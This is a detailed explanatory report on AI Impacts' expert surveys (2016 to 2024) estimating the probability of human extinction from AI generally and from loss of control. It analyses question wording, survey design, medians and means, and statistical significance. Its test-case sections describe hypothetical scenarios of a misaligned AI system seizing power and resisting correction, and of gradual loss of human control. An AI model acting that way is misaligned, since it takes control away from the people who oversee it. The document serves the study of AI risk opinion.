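# AI Impacts' researcher surveys on extinction from AI in general and from loss of control

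## What are these surveys, and how were they run?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of questionnaires in which researchers who publish at leading AI venues estimate how fast the field will advance and how good or bad the consequences will be. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Many of the questions concern timing, such as when machines could fold laundry or do a surgeon's work, and a few concern catastrophe.

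Since 2022, AI Impacts has put two closely related questions about catastrophe from AI to different respondents. For the general question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. For the control question, others estimate the probability that human inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome. In both 2022 and 2023, the typical answer to the control question was higher, even though a catastrophe from loss of control is one kind of catastrophe from AI and so cannot be more probable than all kinds together. How to interpret this depends on whom AI Impacts surveyed and how it divided the questions among them.

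### The four rounds

AI Impacts finds people who recently published at certain venues, looks for their email addresses and writes to them individually. In 2016 and 2022 it used two large conferences, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Machine learning researchers publish most of their work at conferences, so a list of conference authors covers much of the active field. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences, ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), AAAI and IJCAI, and one journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI topics.

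| Round | Dates | Venues sampled | Invitations | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML (2015 papers) | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML (2021 papers) | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR (2022 papers) | 20,066, of which 18,459 arrived | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | the same six (2023 papers) | 19,874 | 1,580 | 10% |

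The 2016 figures come from the 2017 paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the 2022 figures come from AI Impacts' results page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues that also covers the 2022 round. AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table's details of the 2024 round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

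The 2022 pool is smaller because AI Impacts split the collected addresses at random with another team that was running a different survey, so it wrote to only half of the authors. The response rates are not all calculated on the same base. The 15% for 2023 excludes the 1,607 invitations that bounced or failed; the rate for all 20,066 addresses is about 14%. The 10% for 2024 is 2,052 respondents out of all 19,874 addresses. AI Impacts then removed the respondents it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 in the analysis.

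Grace and colleagues also defined "respondent" fairly broadly in 2023, as anyone who answered at least one question. They did not count another 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing. Of the 2,778 respondents, 95% finished. In 2022 only 73% did (536 of 738), which is one reason why some questions in that round have far fewer than 738 answers.

The 2023 survey has the most detailed account of recruitment. The team began with about 21,800 names and found addresses for 92% of them. It sent each address an announcement, then tested payment on two pilot groups, each 5% of the list. It offered one group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity and offered the other nothing. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the other pilot group. It sent invitations to most of the list on 15 October, followed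 by four reminders in nine days.

The invitation was deliberately vague. It described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people with strong views about risk would have less reason to take part or to stay away. Grace explains these choices in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long reply from October 2025 to critics of the method. The response rate of 10 to 20% could still distort the results.

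AI Impacts reused most of the 2016 wording in each later round so that it could compare answers across years. It made small updates to some task descriptions and added a few questions. It tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, and had test respondents explain aloud how they understood the questions.

### Random assignment

No respondent sees the whole questionnaire. The survey software randomly selects which questions each person sees, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023, the survey covered 39 tasks that AI might come to perform. Each person gave estimates for only four of them, and each task received about 250 estimates.

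Giving each respondent only some of the questions keeps the survey short. Grace says it takes about 15 minutes, and busy researchers would be less likely to finish one several times as long. This does little harm to the results, because the questions are assigned at random, so the people who answer any one question are a random sample of all respondents. Their answers can differ from the whole group's by chance, especially when the sample is small, but not systematically in one direction.

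Random assignment also lets the designers test whether wording affects answers. If two random groups get different versions of a question about the same thing, and their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is responsible. Psychologists call such a difference a framing effect. The ESPAI rounds contain a large one. Half of the respondents estimate the probability that AI will reach a milestone within a fixed number of years. The other half estimate how many years it will take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% or 90%. In 2023, when the milestone was machines that outperform human workers at every task, the group given fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while the group given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. AI Impacts had already found this effect in its first round, and it has used both versions ever since.

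In a between-subjects design, different, randomly chosen people get different versions of a question. In a within-subjects design, everyone gets all the versions. That would show directly whether anyone's answers conflict, but people who see the general question and the control question together will probably notice that one contains the other and adjust their answers. A between-subjects design avoids this problem. However, because no one answers both questions, a higher typical answer to the control question shows only a difference between two groups, not that any respondent holds contradictory beliefs.

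In 2022, AI Impacts assigned questions at random, with one exception. People who had taken part in the 2016 round, or in a similar 2019 survey by another team, received the questions they had answered before, so that AI Impacts could follow the same individuals over time. This exception has little bearing on the extinction questions because they were new in 2022.

### Median and mean

The results use two kinds of average throughout. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are listed in order of size. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. If five researchers put the chance of some disaster at 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 58%, the median is 5%. The mean is 15%, three times as high, mostly because of the one answer of 58%.

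The mean and median respond differently when someone changes their answer. If the most worried of the five goes from 58% to 98%, the mean rises to 23% and the median stays at 5%. If instead the person in the middle goes from 5% to 10%, the median doubles while the mean rises only one point, to 16%. So the median is protected against a few extreme answers, but it can jump depending on which round number people near the middle choose.

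### The long-run value question

The oldest question about catastrophe in the series dates from 2016 and depends on the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Under the survey's definition, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They are also asked to consider when machines could do all the work, even if nobody is using them for it yet.

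The long-run value question then begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents say how positive or negative they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run" by dividing 100% among five outcomes. The best is "extremely good", for example because human flourishing grows rapidly, and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between them are a moderately good outcome, a roughly neutral one and one that is "on balance bad".

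Respondents must assume that HLMI will exist, even if they doubt that anyone will ever build it. A figure of 5% for the worst outcome is therefore the chance of that outcome if HLMI exists. The question also doesn't specify a cause, so the same 5% could include the risks of machines that escape control, a war fought with AI weapons and a dictatorship that AI makes permanent.

### Why Grace added questions about extinction

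The last outcome in the long-run value question has an ambiguous label. It gives extinction only as an example, after "e.g.", and the question doesn't define where "on balance bad" ends and "extremely bad" begins. Two researchers could both enter 5% while one is thinking of the death of every human being and the other of mass unemployment and decades of political turmoil, a terrible outcome that people would survive and perhaps recover from. Their answers would be identical in the data, so a headline reporting a 5% chance of extinction would misreport the second researcher's view.

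Grace (2022) wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the levels of badness in the 2016 question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", so she added the general question and the control question, which both explicitly mention human extinction. AI Impacts said the new questions were meant to clarify what participants meant by "extremely bad". They only partly resolved the ambiguity, because both ask about extinction and severe disempowerment together.

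In 2023 AI Impacts added a third version, the 100-year question, which limits the general question to the next one hundred years. By then the differences among the versions had gained a further purpose, which Grace and colleagues describe as showing which scenarios worry researchers and how much the wording alone changes the answers. A gap between answers to the general question and the control question could therefore come from different beliefs about the two risks or from the wording, and the survey design does not separate these explanations by itself.

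The number of people behind each question changed a great deal from one round to the next:

| Question | Answers in 2022 | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run value question | 559 | 2,704 |
| General question | 149 | 1,321 |
| Control question | 162 | 661 |
| 100-year question | not in the survey | 655 |

In 2022 AI Impacts gave its two extinction questions to only some respondents. The questions drew 311 answers, split roughly evenly between them, from about 42% of the 738 people in the round. In 2023 nearly everyone got one of the three versions, with about half getting the general question and a quarter getting each of the others. The general question had almost nine times as many answers as the year before, and the control question about four times as many. For 2024, Portfolio reports 1,489 answers to the three versions combined.

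In 2023 the extinction question came at the end of the survey, after the long-run value question. By then, respondents in all three groups had seen human extinction given as an example of what HLMI might bring and had estimated the probability of "extremely bad" outcomes. Because the order was the same for all three groups, it cannot by itself explain a difference between them. Most respondents answered both questions, and the long-run value question was the same for everyone. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers online, so anyone can use that shared question to check whether the people who received the loss-of-control question were already more pessimistic.

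## What exactly did the extinction questions ask?

All three extinction questions are versions of one sentence. It begins "What probability do you put on", names a cause, and then names the outcome: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differ only in the cause and the time limit:

| Question | Cause | Time limit | First used |
|---|---|---|---|
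| General question | "future AI advances" | none | 2022 |
| Control question | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 2022 |
| 100-year question | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 2023 |

The wording of the general and control questions in the 2022 questionnaire, which AI Impacts exported from its survey software, matches the wording on the results page for the next round, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Comparisons between the two years therefore use answers to identical text. Grace and colleagues bolded the phrases that differ between the two questions when they published the 2023 results, but respondents saw plain text.

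The 2022 export prints the general and control questions one after the other in a block called "Extinction", but no respondent saw both. AI Impacts notes that the export does not preserve page breaks or the order in which people moved through the questions. The block comes near the end, after the questions on AI safety and before those on demographics. One of the safety blocks quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why a highly capable AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human values and acquire resources to achieve them. Some respondents may have read this passage shortly before the extinction question, which could have led them to think of that kind of loss of control.

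Respondents typed a percentage into an empty box. AI Impacts defines its main terms elsewhere in the questionnaire, including HLMI, "feasible" and "AI safety research". The extinction questions come with no definitions, so each respondent had to decide what counts as control, as disempowerment and as an advanced AI system. An optional comment space let respondents explain how they had interpreted the question.

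### What the phrases cover

Respondents could interpret "causing" in more than one way. On a common, broad interpretation, AI advances cause a catastrophe if it would not have happened without them. Suppose two states go to war over the factories that make AI chips, and the war escalates until nobody is left. This counts even if no AI system took part in the fighting, because there would have been no war without AI advances. A stricter respondent would count only catastrophes in which AI is the main cause, and would exclude this one. The choice of interpretation matters most for the general question, because once AI is everywhere, advances in it could contribute in some way to almost any future catastrophe.

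Human extinction is the easier half of the outcome to interpret, although the questions do not require it to be violent or unwelcome. If over several centuries everyone chose to live on as software and nobody had biological children, a respondent who read the questions literally could count that as extinction caused by AI advances.

The other half adds futures in which people survive but have no power over what happens to them. The word "similarly" means that this loss of power has to be about as permanent and severe as extinction. An example is a future in which AI systems confine a few million people to a reserve and humanity never regains control. A pandemic that kills 90% of people does not qualify if the survivors rebuild, and neither does a period of AI rule that ends after fifty years.

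It is harder to say whether the question covers a future in which AI systems permanently make every important decision but treat people well. Humanity would have lost its power completely and forever, which fits the wording. But Grace and colleagues summarise the answers in their abstract as the chance of "outcomes as bad as human extinction", and many people would not consider a pleasant life under machine rule as bad as death. The answer depends on whether a respondent judges severity by how much power people lose or by how bad their lives are.

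The control question has two other unclear terms, "inability" and "control". "Control" could mean being able to stop a system, or the more demanding ability to make it do what people want. A catastrophe might involve a failure of control in at least four ways, some of which fit the question's wording better than others.

The clearest case involves misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from those the developers intended. A system with such goals causes a catastrophe only if people cannot correct or stop it, which is an inability to control it on any reading.

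It is less clear whether an accident counts as loss of control. An AI system that manages a laboratory might release a dangerous organism by mistake, before its operators can react. The operators would have failed to control the system in the ordinary sense, but a respondent who thinks loss of control means an AI resisting its operators might not count it.

The word "inability" is ambiguous when companies are racing. Suppose a company knows how to make its system safe but skips the work because a rival is about to release a similar one. When the system later does something disastrous, people are unable to control it, though they were able to a year earlier. The question does not specify when people must be unable, so one respondent could attribute this catastrophe to inability and another to competition.

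In a slow handover, governments, companies and armies voluntarily give more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems decide faster and better, until people could no longer take the decisions back if they tried. There is no single moment of failure. If people could still reverse the process but never want to, the case falls outside the control question, and perhaps outside the general question too, because power that people can reclaim is not permanently lost.

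A respondent with a broad view of control would include all four, which cover a large share of the ways AI might end in catastrophe, while one with a narrow view would include only the misaligned system that people cannot stop. Two respondents could therefore both answer 10% but mean quite different sets of events.

On any of these readings, the control question asks for the probability that people lose control and that this ends in extinction or disempowerment. It does not ask respondents to assume the loss of control. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that people lose control, and a 20% chance that losing control would end in one of those outcomes, should answer 6%.

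### Four test cases

The cases below apply the general and control questions to specific catastrophes to show where the questions differ. Each outcome is as permanent as the wording requires, except where the case itself makes that doubtful.

| Case | General question | Control question |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI system seizes power | counts | counts |
| Terrorists use AI to make a pathogen that kills everyone | counts | probably does not count |
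| AI speeds up a nuclear war that ends in extinction | counts if AI caused the war or made it fatal | unclear |
| A small group uses obedient AI to rule everyone else forever | unclear | does not count |

The misaligned system is the only case that clearly belongs under both questions, and only if the outcome is permanent. If people defeated the system after ten years and rebuilt, the episode would count under neither question.

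In the terrorism case, the AI system does exactly what its human users want, so on the most natural reading, human inability to control AI systems did not cause the deaths. Someone could argue that it did, because the company that built the system failed to keep terrorists from using it or governments failed to stop its spread, but those are failures to control the people who use AI systems, and the question mentions only the systems. The general question is easier to apply, since AI advances gave the terrorists a weapon they could not otherwise have made. Both questions require an outcome so extreme that a pathogen that killed half the world's population would not count if the survivors recovered.

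The nuclear war requires two judgements. The first is whether AI advances caused it. If the two states would have fought the same war a week later without AI, then AI changed only the date and, judged by what would have happened otherwise, did not cause the war. If AI analysis left leaders four minutes to decide instead of thirty, and they launched on a false alarm that more time would have exposed, AI advances did cause the war. The second judgement is whether humans had lost control, which depends on who or what launched the missiles. Leaders who trusted a mistaken AI warning were still in command because they could have ignored it, whereas an automated system that fired before anyone could intervene was beyond human control when it fired.

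The future in which a small group rules is the hardest to classify. The control question excludes it because the group's AI systems obey. The general question might include it, because AI advances could make a dictatorship permanent by giving the rulers soldiers and police who never disobey. But that question refers to disempowerment "of the human species", and in this future some humans hold more power than anyone has ever had. If the phrase refers to nearly all the people in the species, this future counts, because their loss is as severe as the wording requires. If it refers to humanity collectively, this future doesn't count, because humans still decide the future of the species. A respondent who takes the collective view would leave it out of both questions, even if it worries them more than any other. They could still include it in the long-run value question as an "extremely bad" result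 of HLMI, since that question is not restricted to extinction and disempowerment.

### How the three questions overlap

Every outcome that counts under the control question also counts under the general question. People can lose control of future advanced AI systems only if AI advances produce such systems, so a catastrophe that comes from losing control would not have happened without the advances. For one person who interprets "causing" in the same way throughout, the probabilities have to add up as follows:

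P(general) = P(control) + P(AI catastrophe that loss of control does not cause)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(control) cannot be higher than P(general). Someone who puts 3% on a catastrophe from loss of control and 2% on all other AI catastrophes should answer 5% to the general question. Someone who answers 10% to the control question should answer at least 10% to the general question.

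AI Impacts wrote in 2022 that the more specific control question is "necessarily less probable". That is slightly too strong, because the two probabilities can be equal. A respondent who believes that every AI catastrophe would come from loss of control should give both questions the same probability. A respondent should give the general question a higher probability if they think the terrorists in the test case have any chance of success and don't count their attack as a loss of control.

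The 100-year question also covers part of the general question, but a different part. It includes every cause but only the next century, which for the 2023 respondents ends in 2123. The time limit follows the outcome in the sentence, so the most natural reading is that the extinction or disempowerment itself must happen by then, not just the AI advance that leads to it. AI Impacts relies on the 100-year question being part of the general one when it argues that a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance over all time.

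The 100-year question and the control question overlap, but each covers some outcomes that the other doesn't. A machine takeover in 2060 would count under both, while a takeover in 2200 would count only under the control question. If terrorists used AI to kill everyone in 2060, that would count under the 100-year question but probably not under the control question.

A person can therefore consistently give a higher probability for either the 100-year question or the control question. Suppose a respondent gives 2% to extinction from misuse this century, 1% to a machine takeover this century and 4% to a later takeover, and rules out any other AI catastrophe. Only one of these can happen, so the probabilities can be added. The consistent answers are 3% for the 100-year question, 5% for the control question and 7% for the general question. If the same person thought a later takeover impossible,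 the answers would be 3%, 1% and 3%, respectively. The medians for the 100-year and control questions could therefore differ in either direction without inconsistency. One person's answers would be inconsistent only if the control or 100-year answer were higher than the general answer.

### What the questions leave open

The general and control questions have no time limit, so one respondent may think of the next thirty years, perhaps because other parts of the survey use periods of that length, and another may think of the whole future of humanity. The control question has no 100-year version, so readers cannot compare the two causes over the same fixed period.

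Unlike the long-run value question, neither extinction question requires respondents to assume that HLMI will ever exist. Suppose someone believes there is an 80% chance that HLMI will exist at some point, and a 10% chance that it leads to extinction if it does. Their figure for extinction from HLMI is 10% with the assumption and 8% without it. The general question also covers catastrophes from less capable AI, which could raise the figure again. A person's answer to the general question can therefore be lower or higher than their "extremely bad" figure for HLMI, even apart from the other differences in wording.

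The surveys also have no question in the same form about misuse or war. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people about scenarios in which dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and in which authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations. But respondents rated how much concern each scenario deserves over the next thirty years, not how likely it is, and the scenarios do not have to end in extinction. A version of the control question with "human misuse of future advanced AI systems" as the cause would have allowed a direct comparison. Even then, the two answers would not simply add up to the general answer, because some catastrophes would belong to both categories. For example, a terrorist group could release an AI system that it then fails to control.

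## What did researchers answer in 2022, 2023 and 2024?

In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 5% to the general extinction question and 10% to the loss-of-control question. The 100-year question, new in 2023, had a median answer of 5%. In 2024, the median for the general question rose to 10%. The table lists these results and those for the "extremely bad" part of the long-run value question.

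| Question | Round | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | n/a |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| General | 2024 | n/a | 10% | 18.3% | n/a |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | n/a |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| General, control and 100-year combined | 2024 | 1,489 | n/a | 18.2% | 51% |
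| Long-run value ("extremely bad") | 2016 | n/a | 5% | 9% | n/a |
| Long-run value ("extremely bad") | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Long-run value ("extremely bad") | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 figures from Portfolio. For 2016, the median comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and the mean from AI Impacts. "n/a" means that the figure is not in these sources.

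Between 2022 and 2023, the median answers to the general and control questions stayed the same, and neither mean moved by much more than one percentage point. This is a little surprising, because ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and researchers came to expect HLMI much sooner. The year by which they gave it a 50% chance of being feasible moved from 2060 to 2047.

### How big is the difference between the general and control questions?

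The median answer to the question about extinction from loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, but the means and shares differed much less. The mean for the control question was 4.8 points (about 30%) higher than for the general question in 2022, and 3.2 points (about 20%) higher in 2023. The shares of researchers who gave a probability of at least 10% were even closer, at 51% for the control question and 47% for the general question in 2023.

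A four-point difference in the shares can double the median because people answer in round numbers. In 2023 at least half of the answers to the general question were 5% or lower and 47% were 10% or higher, so at most about 3% of respondents chose a number in between. If about 40 of the 1,321 people had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median for the general question would also have been 10%.

The control question's median was just as close to falling below 10%. About 340 of its 661 respondents gave at least 10%, so if ten of them had answered below 10%, there might have been no gap in the medians to explain. The means also differ in the same direction in both rounds, so the gap does not depend entirely on these few respondents near the median, but it would take a statistical test to tell whether it is larger than chance.

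The 100-year question covers only part of what the general question covers, so its answers should be no higher, and they weren't. They averaged 14.4%, against 16.2% for the general question, and 41% of them were 10% or higher, against 47%. The medians were equal. But answers went up when AI Impacts narrowed the general question by naming loss of control as the cause instead of adding a time limit.

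### "At least 10%" or "greater than 10%"?

Grace and colleagues describe the shares in the last column inconsistently. They write that between 41% and 51% of respondents estimated a "greater than 10%" chance when they report the extinction questions, but "at least" 10% in the abstract and the summary of results. The difference matters because 10% is a natural answer to give, and anyone who answered exactly 10% is included in "at least" but not in "greater than".

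"At least" must be right, because if 51% of respondents had answered the control question with more than 10%, the median would have been more than 10%, and it was 10%. Rounding probably doesn't explain this, since the same table gives other figures to one decimal place, such as 19.9%. The caption of the chart showing these shares uses "10% or higher", and AI Impacts wrote "10% or more" in its short summary of the survey.

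### How widely did the answers vary?

Researchers disagreed widely. On the general question in 2023, the mean answer was 16.2% and the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 points. Since no one can answer less than 0%, a standard deviation that large means some answers were far above the mean. On the control question the standard deviation was 26 points, and both figures were almost the same in 2022.

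The interquartile range gives a better idea of how spread out the answers were. When the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, it is the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up and the answer three quarters of the way up. For the general question it was 19 percentage points in both rounds. The lower of these two answers must lie between 0% and the median of 5%, so the upper one must lie between 19% and 24%. For the control question the range was 29 points, which puts the upper answer between 29% and 39%.

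About a quarter of those who answered the control question gave 29% or more, while the top quarter of answers to the general question started at 24% or lower. Since people favour round numbers, the lower and upper quartiles were probably 1% and 20% for the general question and 1% and 30% for the control question. Grace and colleagues do not list the quartiles, so this is a guess based on the size of the range between them. If it is right, the most sceptical quarter of each group gave about the same answers, and the two groups differed in the middle and at the top.

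Ten invented answers to each question show what such a distribution looks like. Both sets come close to the real median, mean, standard deviation and interquartile range for 2023:

| Question | Ten invented answers (%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 45, 70 | 5% | 15.9% |
| Control | 0, 1, 1, 2, 10, 10, 15, 30, 45, 80 | 10% | 19.4% |

Ten answers are too few to reproduce the survey results exactly. In these lists, 40% and 60% of people give a probability of at least 10%, while the real shares were 47% and 51%, so the lists exaggerate the difference in the middle. They still show that a quarter of researchers considered the danger close to negligible while another quarter put it at 20% or higher.

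Because of this long tail, the mean answer to the general question (16%) is about three times the median (5%), so one person can report 5% and another 16% from the same 1,321 answers. The mean is the natural choice for someone who wants a single probability and is willing to weight all respondents equally, including those who answered 80%. The answers are so spread out that neither number describes a view that most of the field shares.

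### Did the long-run value question give the same picture?

The median probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the mean rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022 and returned to 9% in 2023. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

The reason for the drop is not clear. AI Impacts invited authors from more venues in 2023, which might have brought in people with different opinions. But 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences it used in 2022, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The extinction questions did not show the same drop, and the mean for the general question rose by half a point over the same period. Researchers therefore appear noticeably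 less worried only in their answers to the long-run value question.

Respondents were as divided on this question as on the extinction questions. In 2022, according to AI Impacts, 25% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at exactly 0%, 48% put it at 10% or more, and the other 27% fell in between. In 2023, about 42% put it below 5%, 20% put it at 5% or more but below 10%, and 38% put it at 10% or more, including one in ten of all respondents who put it at 25% or more.

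Many respondents who were optimistic overall still gave the worst outcome a substantial probability. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave at least 5% to "extremely bad". Almost two thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremes. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023, while the median for "extremely bad" did not change.

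Grace and colleagues point out that the answers to the long-run value question are close to the answers about extinction. They suggest that most people who gave some probability to "extremely bad" outcomes were thinking of extinction or similar disempowerment. The medians support this, at 5% for the long-run value question and 5% or 10% for the extinction questions. The means fit less well. In 2023 the mean was 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes and between 14.4% and 19.4% for the three versions of the extinction question, or about 16.6% across everyone who answered any of the three.

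In the same sitting, largely the same researchers gave an average of 9% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome and an average almost twice as high on the extinction question. One would expect the first average to be higher, because "extremely bad" is the broader outcome and the long-run value question assumes HLMI. Catastrophes from less capable AI could account for some of the difference. The format may matter too, since respondents to the long-run value question must divide 100% among five outcomes and can only raise the worst one by lowering another.

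In its methodology FAQ, AI Impacts emphasises that all four questions got similar answers and calls the finding robust. That is fair for its claim that the median researcher puts at least a 5% chance on extinction or something like it, since the median was 5% or higher on all four questions in 2023. The average estimate is much less robust, because it roughly doubles from one question to another. AI Impacts also notes that another team's 2019 survey, which used a similar but not identical long-run question, found a lower median, 2%, for the extremely bad outcome.

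### What changed in 2024?

The 2024 results suggest that researchers had become somewhat more worried by December of that year. Portfolio reports a mean answer to the general question of 18.3%, up from 16.2% in 2023, and a median of 10%, up from 5%. A small shift in answers could have doubled the median, because 47% of respondents had already given at least 10% in 2023. If about another 3% of respondents had done so, the median would have reached 10% that year.

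With the three versions of the question combined, the mean answer in 2024 was 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In 2023, the combined mean was about 16.6%, and about 47% gave at least 10%, as calculated from the separate results for each question. These comparisons are a little less reliable than the one for the general question, because they depend on how many people got each version. If more people got the question about loss of control in one round, the combined mean for that round would be higher even if nobody's opinion had changed.

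A Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives similar figures for the same 1,489 answers, with a mean of 18% and a median of 10%. It does not specify whether the median is for the general question or for all three versions combined. Both are plausible, since the combined median cannot be below 10% if 51% of respondents answered 10% or more.

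Neither Portfolio nor SMARTmania gives separate 2024 results for the control question or the 100-year question, and these cannot be calculated from the combined mean. It is therefore unclear whether the control question still gets higher answers than the general one. If AI Impacts divided the versions in the same proportions as in 2023, the means for the control and 100-year questions must average about 18.1%. Both could be 18.1%, in which case the control question no longer gets higher answers than the general one. They could also be 20.6% for the control question and 15.6% for the 100-year question, as far apart as in 2023.

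The gap between the medians has probably closed. The general question now has a median of 10%, so the control question would have a higher median only if more than half of its respondents answered above 10%. In 2023 barely half of them answered 10% or more, and some of those answered exactly 10%. Their answers would have had to rise a lot in a little over a year, but the combined results show only a modest rise. The two groups could still answer differently even if both medians are 10%. If more people answer 30% or 50% to the control question than to the general one, its mean will be higher.

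## Is the gap between the two medians larger than chance?

When AI Impacts published the 2022 results, it suggested that the control question's higher median could be due to a psychological bias or to noise. Different random groups had answered the two questions, so "there is no logical requirement that their answers cohere". If the control question happened to go to slightly more pessimistic people, its median could be higher even if the wording affected nobody.

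Chance could easily explain the gap between medians of 5% and 10% in a single round. It is much less likely to explain the gap between the means, which is smaller but appeared in both 2022 and 2023.

### How rounding turns a small difference into a large one

Because people favour round numbers, the median can stay at 5% while opinion shifts considerably, as the 2023 results show. In its FAQ, AI Impacts considered what the true median would be if the least worried researchers had left the survey early or skipped the extinction question. On its most pessimistic assumptions, it would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. But the answers reach 10% by about the 54th percentile. The median is 5% for the general question, where 47% of answers were 10% or higher, and 10% for the control question, where 51% were.

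Suppose the wording made no difference, and respondents to either question had the same 48% chance of answering 10% or more, the share who did so across both groups in 2023. A random group of 661 people, the size of the group asked about loss of control, would have a median of 10% or more about one time in five. A random group of 1,321, the size of the group asked about AI in general, would have a median below 10% about nine times in ten. Both would happen in about one survey in six. The medians from a single round are therefore weak evidence that the two questions get different answers.

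With a margin this small, even the rules for cleaning the data could matter. Grace and colleagues changed answers such as "<20" to 20, so an answer of "<10" would count as 10%. There were probably few such answers, but ten people were enough to decide the control question's median.

### Testing the shares

A better test compares the shares of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10%, rather than the medians. The calculation below uses the published shares for 2023, rounded to whole percentages.

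The first step is to combine the two groups. About 621 of the 1,321 people who answered the general question gave at least 10%, as did about 337 of the 661 who answered the control question. That makes about 958 of 1,982 people, or 48.3%. If the wording made no difference, 48.3% is the best estimate of the share in each group who would answer at least 10%.

The second step is to calculate the standard error, which measures how much the difference between two random groups of these sizes typically varies by luck:

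√(0.483 × 0.517 × (1/1,321 + 1/661)) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points

The third step is to divide the observed difference by the standard error. Four points divided by 2.4 gives a z-score of about 1.7. If only chance were at work, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 9% of the time, which is a two-sided p-value of 0.09. The conventional threshold for statistical significance is a p-value below 0.05, so this difference is not statistically significant.

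The difference may miss the conventional 0.05 threshold only because of rounding. Grace and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives the control question's share as 51.4%, but the general question's only as 47%, which could be anything from 46.5% to 47.5%. Depending on the exact number, the p-value lies between about 0.04 and 0.10. The individual answers are online, and counting them would settle this.

A p-value of 0.09 also doesn't rule out an effect of the wording. If the true difference were exactly four points, a survey with groups of these sizes would find a statistically significant difference only about 40% of the time. For an 80% chance, AI Impacts would need about 2,450 people in each group, nearly as many as took part in the whole 2023 round.

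The same test gives clearer results for the 100-year question, where 41% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Compared with 47% for the general question, the z-score is about 2.5 and the p-value is 0.01. Compared with 51% for the control question, they are about 3.6 and 0.0003. Making three comparisons raises the chance that at least one passes by luck, so a common correction is to divide the threshold by three, to about 0.017. Both comparisons with the 100-year question still pass. So respondents' answers depended on which version they received, but on this test it remains unclear whether the control question got higher answers than the general one.

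### Testing the means

The means give a second test, because they take account of how far apart the answers are and not only of which side of 10% they fall on. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. In 2023 that is 23/√1,321, or 0.63 points, for the general question and 26/√661, or 1.01 points, for the control question. The standard error of the difference combines the two:

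√(0.63² + 1.01²) ≈ 1.19 percentage points

The control question's mean was 3.2 points higher, which gives a z-score of about 2.7 and a p-value of 0.007. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about seven out of a thousand surveys.

The table shows both tests for each pair of questions. All the p-values are calculated from the published figures.

| Higher question vs lower question | Round | Difference in share giving at least 10% | p-value | Difference in mean | p-value |
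|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control vs general | 2022 | n/a | n/a | 4.8 points | 0.08 |
| Control vs general | 2023 | 4 points | 0.09 | 3.2 points | 0.007 |
| General vs 100-year | 2023 | 6 points | 0.01 | 1.8 points | 0.09 |
| Control vs 100-year | 2023 | 10 points | 0.0003 | 5.0 points | 0.0002 |

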